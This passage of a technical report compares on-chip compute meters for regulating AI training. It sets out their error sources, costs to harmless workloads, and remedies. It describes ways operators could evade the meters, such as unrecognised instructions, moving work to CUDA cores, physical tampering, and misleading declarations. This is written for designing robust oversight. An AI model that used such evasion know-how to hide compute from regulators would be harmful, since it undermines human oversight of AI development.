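| Input | The signal is on whenever any stage of a tensor core is working | The type, dimensions and format are right for every arithmetic instruction |
| Multiplier | One peak rate, or one per format | One weight for each combination of dimensions and format |
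| CUDA cores | A fixed allowance per cycle | More instruction types, each with a weight |
| Resets, storage and signing | Same checks | Same checks |

The operation counter needs more checks. If a chip supported five sets of dimensions in six formats, with and without sparsity, its table would have 60 entries for the tensor cores alone. Auditors could test each entry by running a matrix multiplication of known size, as Pedersen and colleagues did, but they would also need a complete list of instructions from the manufacturer.

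The upper-bound meter has fewer properties to verify, but auditors would need the circuit design to prove that its signal never misses a cycle, because running test programs cannot prove this. O'Gara and colleagues recommend formal verification, a mathematical proof that a component behaves as specified, for the most security-critical parts. Formally verifying a single rule about when a signal must be on is easier than verifying a full table of instructions.

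A new number format widens the difference between the meters. The maximum number of operations a processor block could execute per cycle rose from 8,192 on the H100, in FP8, to 32,768 on the GB200, in NVFP4. An upper-bound meter with one rate for all formats would need only that number changed, and the meter on the chip would not need to change if the regulator multiplied the cycle count by the rate. A meter that counts cycles separately for each format would need one new register and one new rate. An operation counter would need a new weight for every set of dimensions that NVFP4 supports.

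An overlooked format could make the reading too low, and how quickly the manufacturer can fix such a mistake depends on where it stores the weights. If the weights are part of the circuit, they stay wrong for the life of the chip. Petrie and Aarne estimate that new chips with a built-in change would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older hardware in frontier AI development. If the weights are in firmware, the manufacturer could correct them much sooner, but auditors would then have to check every update and make sure that operators cannot reinstall an older version.

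## Which errors make each meter read too low

An overlooked number format can make either meter read too low. The main argument for the upper-bound meter is that fewer other mistakes can do the same. Software can change how many operations the tensor cores execute in an active cycle, but it cannot raise that number above the peak. If a program wastes part of a cycle, because nobody tuned it or because someone wants to disguise it, the meter still records a full cycle's worth of operations:

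upper-bound reading ÷ executed operations = peak operations per cycle ÷ average operations per active cycle

This ratio is never below 1 as long as the premises of the bound hold. An H100 can execute at most about 1.08 million operations per cycle, so 10^25 operations take at least 9.2 × 10^18 active cycles, summed over all the chips in a cluster. A developer can use more cycles by leaving circuits idle or switching from FP8 to BF16.

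An operation counter with a complete and correct table would resist this kind of disguise equally well, because it would record all 10^25 operations however the program arranged them. The upper-bound meter's advantage is that it needs only a correct ceiling, not a correct table entry for every instruction.

The slack in a reading can also offset some errors. If a meter on an H100 applied the FP8 rate to BF16 work, its timer could miss up to half of the active cycles before the reading became too low. If a meter on a GB200 applied the NVFP4 rate to the same work, its timer could miss up to three-quarters. But a developer who wanted to exploit a faulty timer could use the fastest format and keep the tensor cores fully busy, which would leave no slack to offset the missed cycles.

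Using a separate rate for each format makes the reading more accurate but removes much of this protection against undercounting. If such a meter misclassified NVFP4 work on a GB200 as BF16, it would record a quarter of the operations.

### Instructions the counter does not recognise

An instruction missing from an operation counter's table can account for nearly all of a program's work.

Nvidia has changed its main matrix instructions twice since the A100, from warp-level instructions to instructions for a group of warps in the H100, and then to single-thread instructions in Blackwell. A reply in *What is the different between “SM: Pipe Tc Cycles Active”...*, a thread on the company's developer forum, lists all three kinds. If a designer reused an operation counter's table from the A100 in an H100, the counter would record nothing for matrix multiplications that used the H100's new instructions.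 A timer on the tensor cores would still count those cycles, because the same circuits execute all three kinds.

A missing table entry is also easy to exploit on a large scale, since one change to a program would hide work on every chip of the same model. In his 2024 licensing design, Petrie gives priority to attacks like this, which someone could apply to thousands of chips at low cost.

A wrong weight makes the count too high or too low by a fixed factor. According to Pedersen and colleagues, the 16-bit matrix instruction on the V100, the A100's predecessor, performs 8,192 operations, compared with 4,096 for the typical instruction on the A100. Using the A100's weight on a V100 would therefore halve the count, and the reverse mistake would double it.

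*FP8 is All You Need (Part 2)* (2026), a paper on running high-precision calculations on low-precision tensor cores, acknowledges that an earlier draft counted some multiply-and-add steps as one operation each but divided the totals by peak rates that counted each step as two. An independent review found the inconsistency. The same error in a meter's table would halve the reading for the affected instructions.

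A regulator may be able to correct a wrong weight afterwards, but nobody can recover a count that the chip never made. A designer could reduce this risk by giving every unrecognised tensor-core instruction a default weight. The default would have to exceed the largest weight in the current table, because newer instructions often multiply larger matrices. The operation counter would then behave like an upper-bound meter for unrecognised instructions.

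### A peak rate that is too low

An upper-bound meter can read too low if it assumes a peak rate below what the chip can do, just as an operation counter can if it uses a wrong weight. On the H100, the peak is the same for 8-bit integers and FP8, so a designer can use either as the 8-bit peak. But for the B300, a later Blackwell chip, *FP8 is All You Need (Part 2)* lists a tensor-core peak of 5,000 trillion operations per second in FP8 and only 167 trillion for 8-bit integers. A meter that used the integer figure for all 8-bit work could read 30 times too low.

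A test multiplication of known size, run in the fastest format, would quickly expose an error that large. On an H100, the test should also reveal errors of a few per cent, but it would be harder to interpret on a GB200, where readings are already slightly low.

However, a test can only cover formats and instructions that the auditors know about. To rule out a faster mode that no public program uses, they would need the design of the tensor core, which shows how many multiplications its circuits can perform at once.

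### Active cycles the timer misses

Even with the right rate, a meter can measure the wrong signal. Nvidia's profiling tool has two similarly named activity counters, "Tensor" and "TC" (for Tensor Core), which cover different pipelines according to the tool's descriptions. The user who started the forum thread had a program whose only matrix instructions were Blackwell's newest ones, which the tool lists under TC, and could not understand why the Tensor counter also showed activity.

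According to the reply, TC is a control unit, and the tensor cores do the multiplication. The newest instructions pass through the TC unit on their way to the tensor cores, so they update both the TC and Tensor counters. Warp-level instructions bypass the TC unit and update only the Tensor counter, so a meter that read only the TC counter would miss them.

A designer could easily overlook this because, according to the reply, the two counters usually give very similar readings for the newest instructions. A TC-based meter might therefore pass every test that uses up-to-date software. The TC counter can even read higher than the Tensor counter, because the control unit also handles instructions that do not multiply matrices. How much work a program could hide from a TC-based meter depends on how fast the older instructions run on newer chips, which the reply does not cover.

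A meter can also read too low if it times only one of the four tensor cores in each processor block and multiplies by four. The two newer kinds of instruction should keep all four active in the same cycles, but warp-level instructions can keep them busy to different degrees, and a program that used only the three untimed cores would leave the reading at zero. Treating the whole block as active whenever any of the four is working avoids this undercount.

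The safest place for a timer is therefore at the arithmetic circuits themselves, where all the instruction routes meet. Petrie notes that his 2025 off-switch design has a similar weakness, because a program might use only parts of the chip that no security block controls. He proposes auditing the physical layout and making sure that several blocks control every path for calculations and data. An auditor of an upper-bound meter would have to check every path into the tensor cores.

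### Arithmetic outside the tensor cores

In ordinary training, a timer on the tensor cores misses only about 0.2% of the operations. A developer could try to evade it by moving the matrix multiplications to the CUDA cores as well.

That is possible, but the work would take much longer. In each cycle, an H100's tensor cores can execute 16 times as many operations on 16-bit numbers as its CUDA cores can on 32-bit numbers, or about eight times as many if the CUDA cores also use 16-bit numbers. The table shows how long 16,384 H100s, the number Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, would take to execute 10^25 operations if they always ran at their maximum rate.

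| Circuits and format | Operations per block per cycle | Days to reach 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Tensor cores, FP8 | 8,192 | 3.6 |
| Tensor cores, BF16 or FP16 | 4,096 | 7.1 |
| CUDA cores, 16-bit | 512 | 53 |
| CUDA cores, 32-bit | 256 | 106 |

The CUDA cores are slightly faster here than the 16-fold and eightfold differences suggest because they can run at 1,980 MHz instead of 1,830. Real programs never sustain these rates. At 40% of the peak, the job would take 18 days on the tensor cores in BF16 and more than four months on the CUDA cores with 16-bit numbers.

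Few companies would accept such a delay, or use over seven times as many chips to finish on the same date. A government that wanted to hide a training run from a treaty partner might accept the delay. The tensor-only meter would then read zero for a run above the EU threshold. The CUDA cores' slowness therefore discourages evasion, but it does not make the meter's reading a reliable upper bound. An operation counter that covered only the tensor cores would also miss this run.

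This route is even slower relative to the tensor cores on newer chips. A GB200 block has tensor cores twice as fast as those in an H100 block but the same number of CUDA cores, so the tensor cores' speed advantage grows from 16-fold to 32-fold. On the B300, the FP8 peak is 60 times the 32-bit peak of the CUDA cores.

Adding a fixed allowance for the CUDA cores would close the gap, but it would also add operations to the count when a warp is only waiting for data. Using existing counters may be a tighter method. *How to get Nsight Compute timeline of tensor cores and cuda cores?*, another forum thread, explains that the CUDA cores' multiply-and-add circuits have their own activity readings, one for the "light" pipeline and one for the "heavy" pipeline. It suggests averaging the two to estimate how busy the CUDA cores are.

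An upper-bound meter could multiply the time each pipeline runs by that pipeline's peak rate. It would have to include both pipelines, since a program might use one more than the other. Auditors would also have to confirm that no other circuit performs ordinary arithmetic on 16-bit or 64-bit numbers.

### Clock and power signals

A meter that counts seconds depends on its timer as well as on the activity signal, so a timer that runs 10% slow lowers the reading by 10%. O'Gara and colleagues warn that someone might slow down or speed up a real-time clock by changing its environment or interfering with its power supply.

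A meter that misses some of the chip's active time might still give a valid upper bound. Pedersen and colleagues measured an H100's average clock speed under heavy load. At that speed, a meter that assumed 1,830 MHz could miss up to 26% of the active time before its reading fell too low. Better cooling or a less demanding program could let the chip run faster and use up that margin.

A meter that counts tensor-core cycles does not need to measure time, but it needs a signal that shows which cycles are active. That signal can come from the instruction decoder, which switches it on when it recognises a tensor instruction. This design makes the upper-bound meter vulnerable to the operation counter's worst error, because an unrecognised instruction would not switch the signal on and its cycles would not be counted.

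A meter could be more reliable if it counted the clock pulses that reach a tensor core. The core can calculate only when it receives these pulses, and chips often save power by blocking them from idle units, a technique known as clock gating. The meter would not have to recognise any instructions, and software could not stop the count without also stopping the arithmetic. If the gate stayed open while the core waited for data, the reading would be too high, but the upper bound would still be valid.

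A signal based on the power supply would work similarly but would probably be less precise. Switching a unit's power off and on takes longer than blocking its clock, so a chip would leave the power on during short pauses. The meter would also have to combine the signal with a count of clock cycles.

A clock-based signal would still need careful auditing, because a tensor core may contain several clock gates that open at different times, and a meter that monitored only one could miss work in the rest of the unit. Counting pulses before they reach any gate would avoid this, but the meter would then also count pulses while the tensor core was idle.

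Two of Petrie's ideas could make such a signal harder to remove. In his 2024 paper, he proposes tying usage checks to operations that a chip must perform often and cannot easily do without. In his 2025 paper, he recommends placing security transistors right beside the logic they control, so that trying to alter them could damage the chip. A designer could combine these ideas in a circuit that counts each clock pulse and also passes it on, so that a tensor core cut off from the counter would have no clock. Petrie does not propose this circuit, and it might be hard to build, because a clock signal has to arrive at exactly the right time and he suggests putting security blocks where small delays do no harm.

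### Direction and size of the errors

The table compares the main errors. "Margin" is how far an upper-bound reading would, without the error, exceed the number of operations executed.

| Error | Meter | Direction | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction missing from the table | Operation counter | Too low | All the operations in that instruction |
| Wrong weight | Operation counter | Either | A fixed factor, often 2 |
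| Peak rate too low | Upper-bound meter | Too low once the margin is used up | A fixed factor, up to 30 in the B300 example |
| Timer misses active cycles | Upper-bound meter | Too low once the margin is used up | The share of cycles missed |
| Wrong number format | Upper-bound meter with a rate for each format | Either | Up to 4 on a GB200, between BF16 and NVFP4 |
| Timer runs slow | Upper-bound meter that counts seconds | Too low once the margin is used up | The share of time lost |
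| CUDA cores left out | Either | Too low | About 0.2% in ordinary training, everything if a program avoids the tensor cores |
| Switched-off threads counted as working | Operation counter | Too high | The share of threads switched off |
| Idle circuits in active cycles | Upper-bound meter | Too high | Peak divided by average operations per cycle |

The upper-bound meter can therefore fail as badly as the operation counter. A timer on the wrong signal could make the meter miss almost all of a job, and a missing table entry could do the same to the counter. But the counter depends on many more separate facts, and those facts change more often.

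A chip that contained both meters could use each to check the other. The operation count should never exceed the upper bound. If it did, the timer missed cycles, the peak rate was set too low, or the counter's weights were too high. If the counter failed to recognise an instruction, the tensor cores would appear to execute few operations while active, but an inefficient program would look similar. The check would also fail if both meters relied on the same faulty decoder.

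Petrie argues that a failed consistency check must have a serious consequence, such as cancelling the rest of a chip's licence. For a meter that only reports a total, the equivalent might be to record the whole period as if the chip had run at its peak speed.

### Physical tampering and work on other chips

Neither meter by itself can withstand physical tampering. Someone who can alter the chip may be able to interrupt the wires that carry the activity signal or the instruction data. The meter would still work, but its total would be based on false data. Petrie considers this difficult to prevent in general.

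Tampering is at least hard to repeat at scale. The most advanced chips have features smaller than most common circuit-editing tools can resolve, according to Petrie's 2025 paper, and an attacker would have to alter each chip separately. Ansari argues that governance hardware should aim to be tamper-evident rather than tamper-proof, and compares this with International Atomic Energy Agency inspections. Tamper-evident hardware lets an inspector quickly see that an attack has taken place, but does not prevent it.

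A rough calculation shows why this could be enough. Suppose every chip in a cluster does the same amount of work and the readings have no margin. To hide half of the work, an operator must tamper with at least half of the chips, so an inspector who examines ten at random has a 99.9% chance of finding an altered one. If the operator hides only a tenth of the work, examining ten chips gives a 65% chance and examining 44 gives a 99% chance. These figures assume that inspectors always recognise tampering. O'Gara and colleagues caution that the growing complexity of chips makes hidden changes harder to find, though it also makes attacks more difficult.

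The total for a model can be too low even when every meter is accurate. In an example from Petrie and Aarne, a developer claims that 80% of a data centre's computing serves users and only 20% is for training, when the whole facility is working on one training run. A developer could also do part of the work elsewhere and bring in the results as ordinary outside data. Petrie and Aarne propose logging the computation behind each piece of data, and recording the amount of any outside data along with a digital fingerprint that identifies it. For a million separate sources, the log would be about 30 megabytes.

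## What overestimation costs harmless workloads and how to limit it

The assumption that keeps an upper-bound meter from reading too low also makes it read too high for jobs that leave the chip partly idle. The reading can be many times the amount of arithmetic these jobs did, even if they have nothing to do with training a powerful model.

### Whose readings are most inflated

Text generation is probably the largest such workload. A language model first processes the whole prompt (prefill) and then writes its answer one token at a time (decode). To produce each token, the chip has to read the model's active parameters from memory, which usually takes much longer than the arithmetic. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), the tensor cores are largely idle during decode.

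*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) derives how much arithmetic the chip can do for each byte it reads. If a program writes M answers at once, a layer with an N×K table of 16-bit parameters needs 2MNK operations. The table takes up 2NK bytes, so:

operations per byte = 2MNK ÷ 2NK = M

An H100 can read about 3 trillion bytes per second from its memory, the figure Petrie and Aarne use. When it writes 32 answers at once, it can therefore run at no more than 96 TFLOP/s, or 9.7% of its BF16 peak. With one answer, the limit is 3 TFLOP/s, or 0.3%. A program would have to write about 330 answers at once before arithmetic became the bottleneck.

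Real programs fall below these ceilings because the chip also has to read stored data about each conversation and may not reach its full memory speed. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) found that in single-user tests, the H100 used a smaller share of its peak memory speed than the other GPUs compared.

Broad measures of activity hide this idleness. *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026), a study of text generation on an H100, warns that a GPU can look busy for reasons that have little to do with useful work. Electric power is not a much better measure. Golden, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *The xPU-athalon* that Nvidia's GPUs draw 45% to 60% of their rated power during decode, while AMD's MI300 draws 75% to 100%.

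Many scientific programs simulate physical systems with 32-bit or 64-bit numbers and make little use of the tensor cores. An H100's CUDA cores can execute at most 67 TFLOP/s on 32-bit numbers, so a meter that applied the FP8 peak to the whole chip would overstate the compute used by even a perfectly efficient program by a factor of 30.

Small research models don't necessarily use chips less efficiently than large ones. In Pedersen and colleagues' data on training jobs, the six jobs on eight H100s averaged 28.7% MFU, while the nine jobs on 5,888 chips averaged 13.6%. The 76 jobs on 256 chips averaged 20.1%, but their efficiency varied widely, with a standard deviation of 12.6 percentage points.

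The table converts these figures into overestimates. The loose reading is powered time multiplied by the FP8 peak. The tight reading is active tensor cycles multiplied by the FP8 rate per cycle. It assumes active cycles track operations as closely as they did in Pedersen and colleagues' controlled tests. The training figures are measurements, while the other two are ceilings calculated from the chip's specifications.

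| Work on H100s | Share of BF16 peak | Loose reading ÷ operations | Tight reading ÷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text generation, 32 answers at once | At most 9.7% | At least 21 | 2 |
| Training on 8 chips | 28.7% | 7 | About 2 |
| Training on 256 chips | 20.1% | 10 | About 2 |
| Training on 5,888 chips | 13.6% | 15 | About 2 |
| 32-bit simulation on CUDA cores | At most 6.8% | At least 30 | 0, or at least 2 with an allowance for CUDA cores |

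The tight reading removes almost all of the difference between workloads. The remaining factor of two comes from the number format and would disappear if the meter could detect that the work was in BF16. Some scientific programs are an exception because they use the tensor cores with 64-bit numbers, for which Nvidia lists an H100 peak of only 67 TFLOP/s. If the activity signal covered that work too, a meter with a single FP8 rate would overstate it by a factor of about 32, however efficient the program was.

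Leaving a debugging setting on can inflate a loose reading further. If the robotics job that did this would otherwise have matched the 20.1% average for its size, the setting would have raised its loose reading from 10 times the operations required to 25 times.

### What an inflated reading costs

In the hypothetical job on 1,024 H100s, only the loose reading, 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, exceeded the EU threshold. The developer's legal position would depend on which kind of meter the regulator chose, even though the chips did the same work in every case.

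The AI Act counts the compute used to train a model, so a high reading would not by itself place this developer above the threshold. But if a regulator treated the reading as the model's training compute, the developer would have to notify the European Commission within two weeks and take on the duties for models with systemic risk. The Commission can also request information, evaluate a model and, since August 2026, fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

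A company can contest its model's classification by rebutting the presumption of systemic risk with evidence about what the model can do, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). That process does not fit this error well, because the developer in the example would have a simpler objection, that its model never used 10^25 operations. It would need a way to correct the count before anyone discussed the model's capabilities.

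The same error would do more harm in a hardware limit, because it would stop the workload early. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes tamper-proof caps on the number of operations, along with licences that chips can check offline. If a cap of 10^25 FLOP relied on the loose reading, the 1,024 chips would stop after 57 of their 90 days, having executed about 10^24 operations, a tenth of what the cap was meant to allow.

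Restarting a halted job could take months. Petrie and Aarne give an example in which a system halts a job at 10^26 FLOP and holds back outside data for three months, so that nobody can evade the limit by continuing from a saved copy of the model. A developer whose allowance ran out because of an inflated reading would face the same delay. Even a seven-day halt during a 90-day run wastes nearly 8% of the chip time, which is more than the 5% increase in cost that they guess might be acceptable if regulations required the hardware.

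Showing that a flagged job was harmless can also require a developer to reveal trade secrets, because these are often the best evidence of what the job did. Petrie and Aarne discuss this problem for software that tries to recognise forbidden workloads, and suggest that a developer could reproduce the false alarm with a different, harmless program instead of revealing the real one. For a compute meter, such a test could show that harmless work sometimes produces a high reading, but not that the reading in question came from harmless work.

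### How many harmless users would come near a limit

The opposing view is that these burdens are mostly theoretical because frontier thresholds are so high. Even by the loose reading, one H100 would take about 160 years to reach 10^25 FLOP, eight would take 20 years, and 256 would take more than seven months. A university group's reading could be 30 times too high and still be far below the limit.

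Rules can also exclude small users from the start. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) limits its proposals to the use of thousands of AI chips for several months, partly to avoid intruding on smaller projects. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10^20 FLOP/s as a possible threshold for cluster capacity, which about 50,000 H100s would reach at their FP8 peak. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) notes that the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market.

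This argument is convincing for most academic work, but it has two gaps. The first is that some thresholds are below the frontier. The European Commission uses 10^23 FLOP as part of its test for whether a model is general-purpose, and eight H100s would reach that threshold on the loose reading in 73 days. One model the Commission looked at when it set this figure has 3.8 billion parameters and used about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. If its chips had worked at half their peak rate, a meter based on powered time would have read 1.5 × 10^23, even with the right number format.

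The other gap is large companies that mostly run models for users. On a service with 10,000 H100s, a meter that gives a loose upper bound would reach 10^25 FLOP in six days. None of that is training, unless the answers become private training data, but a meter on the chip cannot distinguish serving from training. Several times a month, the company would have to prove what its chips were doing, or the regulator would have to ignore most of the alarms.

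### What a reading has to prove

Whether overestimation matters also depends on the claim. If a developer claims to have used no more than 10^25 operations, an upper-bound reading of 8 × 10^24 is enough to prove it, even if the true figure is a tenth of that. A reading of 1.6 × 10^25 would be inconclusive, because the true figure could be above or below 10^25.

An upper bound can show that a developer stayed within a compute limit, but not that it exceeded one. To prove a violation, a regulator needs a lower bound on the number of operations the chips executed, or a count accurate enough to serve as one. A developer might need the same kind of evidence, for instance if an agreement required it to use at least a fifth of its computing for safety tests. With only an upper-bound meter, it could appear to comply by leaving the chips active but mostly idle.

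An operation counter can support claims about either an upper limit or a minimum, but different errors matter for each. An upper limit can be wrong if the counter misses an instruction, while a minimum can be inflated by operations that do no useful work, such as padding or multiplications that a program repeats for no reason. A count of executed operations shows that the chip did the arithmetic, but not that the arithmetic served the stated purpose.

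If a developer claims that training accounts for at most 20% of a data centre's work, the regulator needs an upper bound on training and a lower bound on the total to check it. If the regulator used an upper bound for the total as well, it could overstate the work done by an inefficient text-generation service, making a large training run look like a small part of the whole.

### Accounting for all of a developer's compute

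The strictest kind of claim is that a developer has declared all of its computing. In what Baker and colleagues call compute accounting, a verifier estimates how much computing took place and checks that the declared work explains nearly all of it. Any gap between the two could contain undeclared work, so an overestimate is a nuisance for honest developers and also makes it easier for dishonest ones to conceal work.

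Baker and colleagues designed their methods for sensors outside the chip, such as electricity meters. They stress that such sensors offer no simple way to work out how fast a chip is calculating, since utilisation can range from below 1% to around 90%. Their simplest option avoids the problem by counting the hours in which chips were active and assuming that the declared work ran efficiently:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × assumed utilisation)

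The 1,024-chip job used about 2.2 million chip-hours and required 1.5 × 10^24 operations, if it did not recompute activations. If the verifier assumed 50% utilisation, which Baker and colleagues describe as common for training, the declared work would account for only 860,000 chip-hours, or 39% of the total. At that utilisation, the chips could have performed 2.4 × 10^24 undeclared operations in the remaining 1.35 million chip-hours, more than the job itself required. An honest developer whose chips reached only 20% of their peak would have no easy way to show that they had not done this undeclared work.

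In another option from Baker and colleagues, the verifier estimates how many operations the hardware executed and allows a limited number of repeated operations for each one the model required. They would estimate the executed total from power and other measurements, but an operation counter could supply it directly. In the example, the unexplained part would fall to 3%, the share due to padding, if the program recomputed nothing. With full recomputation, it would be 27% unless the verifier accepted the developer's word that the repeated arithmetic was recomputation. Banning recomputation would close the gap, but they expect this to make training substantially less efficient.

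They consider this option easier to apply to text generation, where the chip doesn't need to recompute activations, but they overlook padding. When a program writes a single answer, padding can make the chip execute many times the required number of operations. A verifier would have to calculate the padding from the program's tile sizes or allow for it in some other way.

A cycle-based meter could also work if the verifier estimated the declared work in cycles too. The verifier could rerun a sample of that work on trusted chips of the same model, read their meters, and scale up the result. An inefficient program would then raise both the verifier's estimate and the developer's meter reading, so an honest developer would have no discrepancy to explain. This extends Baker and colleagues' idea of rerunning part of a workload, but they do not propose it for this kind of meter.

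The weak point is that the developer chooses the program. It could declare a slow BF16 version of its training run, secretly use a faster FP8 version with similar results, and use the remaining half of the tensor cycles for something else. This is why Baker and colleagues assume efficient programs. To limit false alarms, they suggest using the best utilisation developers can achieve in practice, rather than an extreme one, and helping honest developers reach it, possibly with compensation. They also suggest checking whether a chip's power use over time matches the declared work.

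Ambiguous readings become more dangerous when a developer can choose a different explanation for each server. In an example from Baker and colleagues, one server's measurements fit either 100 operations of workload A or 200 of workload B, and a second server's fit either 200 of A or 100 of B. A developer that ran 200 operations of B on the first server and 200 of A on the second could declare 100 of A on the first and 100 of B on the second. The declaration would match every measurement but omit half of the work. The verifier could object that no sensible developer would assign the work as declared, because swapping the two workloads would have doubled the output.

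### How errors add up across chips

To combine the readings of all the chips that contributed to one model, without including unrelated jobs, Petrie and Aarne describe a log that follows the data:

1. Each chip restarts, which clears its memory. It receives a new session number and a count of zero.
2. Whenever the chip sends data to another chip, it attaches its whole log, which lists the count for every session that could have influenced the data.
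3. The receiving chip adds any sessions missing from its own log. If a session is already there, it keeps the higher count.

The total for a model is the sum of the counts in the final log. Keeping a separate entry for each session prevents double counting. Suppose one chip executes 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second chip, which executes another 1,000 and sends its result back. If each chip kept only a running total, the second would report 3,000, and the first would add that to its own 2,000 and record 5,000. With separate entries, the log lists 2,000 and 1,000, which add up to the correct total of 3,000.

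Petrie and Aarne leave open how each chip obtains its own count, so either meter could supply it. The errors then behave differently depending on their cause:

- If every chip overstates its work by the same factor, the total is too high by that factor. A factor of two on one chip is still a factor of two on 100,000.
- If the factors differ, the total is too high by their average, weighted by how many operations each chip executed.
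- Random errors that are as likely to be high as low mostly cancel out. If each of 1,024 chips had an independent error of about 5%, the error in the total would be about 0.16%.

A regulator that needs an upper bound should therefore add its margin for random errors to the total rather than to each chip's reading. Adding 5% to each reading would raise the total by 5%, although a margin of 0.5% on the total would cover about three times the expected error. Adding the margin to the total doesn't help with errors that all the chips share, such as the shortfall of about one percentage point on the GB200, or with errors that an operator causes on purpose.

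The log can overstate a model's compute even when every meter is exact, because it includes everything a chip has done since its last restart. Suppose 200 H100s serve users for 60 days and then spend one day writing training data for a new model. When the chips send the data, all 61 days of their compute enter the model's log. With the loose reading, that adds 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP instead of the 3.4 × 10^22 for the day spent writing the data. The developer could avoid this by restarting the chips before they begin the new task, which takes little effort but is easy to forget.

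The log can also undercount compute, though this error is smaller. Petrie and Aarne note that it may miss work towards messages that a chip never sends, such as failed attempts to write a training example. The European Commission wants providers to include the compute for private synthetic data that they later discard. If a chip produced only rejected examples and sent nothing on, the model's log would omit its work, even with an upper-bound meter.

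The chip may execute more operations before a data transfer finishes. Petrie and Aarne would cover these by adding a fixed allowance to the sender's count. The receiver keeps the highest count for each session instead of adding the counts together, so the allowance enters the total once per session rather than once per message.

### Ways to limit the overestimate

The table applies five remedies to the 1,024-chip job, starting from the loose reading of 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Remedies marked "Inference" follow from how the meters work, but none of the proposals discussed here includes them as a way to limit overestimates.

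| Remedy | New reading or limit | Still an upper bound? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count only active tensor cycles | 3.2 × 10^24 | Yes, with an allowance for the CUDA cores | Inference; the signal exists |
| Also use a separate rate for each format | 1.6 × 10^24 | Yes, if the meter identifies formats correctly | Inference; some separate signals exist |
| Raise the threshold to 10^26 | Reading unchanged, limit ten times higher | Yes | Published, but for another reason |
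| Assume 50% utilisation | 7.9 × 10^24 | No | Published as a way to estimate compute |
| Let the developer answer a high reading with a detailed count | 1.6 × 10^24, if it does so | Yes, if the count is reliable | Inference; related ideas published |

A tighter activity signal reduces overestimation the most for the least trouble. It lowers the reading fivefold here, and by more for text generation, and the developer has to disclose only a number of cycles, not what the job was for. The separate rates are the next most helpful, especially for 64-bit scientific work, but they remove some of the margin that protects the meter against undercounting.

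Raising the threshold is simple, and Erben and colleagues already recommend 10^26 FLOP to exclude older models. But raising it to compensate for a loose meter would let the companies with the most efficient software do the most computation before reaching it, and those are often the companies a frontier rule is aimed at. When a loose meter reads 10^26, a BF16 job at 20% of its peak would have executed 10^25 operations, while an FP8 job at 45% could have executed 4.5 × 10^25.

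The European Commission's guidelines already include a discount for utilisation in the usual hardware estimate, which multiplies the number of chips by their peak rate, the time and the average utilisation. In the Commission's example, an image model took 200,000 hours on A100s. With a peak of 300 TFLOP/s and an assumed utilisation of 50%, the estimate is about 10^23 FLOP. Without the discount, it would be about 2 × 10^23.

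The discount turns an upper bound into an estimate. If the chips had run at 60%, the result would be 17% too low. The result would remain an upper bound only if the assumed utilisation were higher than any developer could achieve, and a value that high, such as 90%, would barely reduce the reading. The Commission can accept an estimate because it asks for one within 30% of the reported figure, not a guarantee. Its *General FAQ* says the guidelines are not legally binding, although the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

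An assumed utilisation of 50% stays within that margin if the true value is between 35% and 65%. The 608 training jobs that Pedersen and colleagues studied averaged 25%, and the estimate for a job at that level would be twice the true figure. A measured value would be better, but Golden and colleagues found that chip makers define "utilisation" differently, and a provider that entered the share of time the chip was busy would greatly overstate its compute.

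A meter reading could serve as a legal estimate if its error is within the same 30% margin. In the 1,024-chip example, with errors given as a share of the reading, a count of executed operations would be 3% above the required total, or 27% above it if the program recomputed all its activations, so it would be acceptable either way. Active tensor seconds at the BF16 peak would be 28% too high without recomputation, which is barely acceptable, and 46% too high with it, which exceeds the margin. A reading based on the FP8 rate would be off by at least half, so it could support a claim to be below the threshold but could not replace the provider's estimate.

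Companies could also keep different kinds of work on different chips. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* reports that some services already run prefill and decode on separate groups of chips because it is more efficient. A regulator could apply a lower rate to a decode group, but it would need to make sure nobody trained a model on those chips. For scientific programs, Baker and colleagues suggest moving the work to other kinds of chips, developing a separate check for each program, or inspecting the code if it is not sensitive. Inspection would suit much academic research, where the code is often public.

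The remaining remedy is to use the upper bound by default and let the developer answer a high reading with a more detailed count. A developer would reveal only the bound if it was below the limit, and could otherwise release a signed count of operations by format for the period in question. Petrie and Aarne propose something similar for general activity logs, which could stay on site, like an aircraft's black box, until an incident makes them worth reading.

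The chip would have to record the detailed count from the beginning, since nobody can reconstruct it after a dispute has started. It would therefore need both meters, and auditors could not treat the operation counter as a minor extra. Developers would use the counter only when it lowered their reading, so an instruction missing from the count would matter most in those cases. A regulator could accept small corrections based on the count alone and ask for a sample of the work to rerun when the count was far below the bound. Text-generation services would face that request most often, but rerunning a few minutes of decode takes much less compute than repeating part of a training run.
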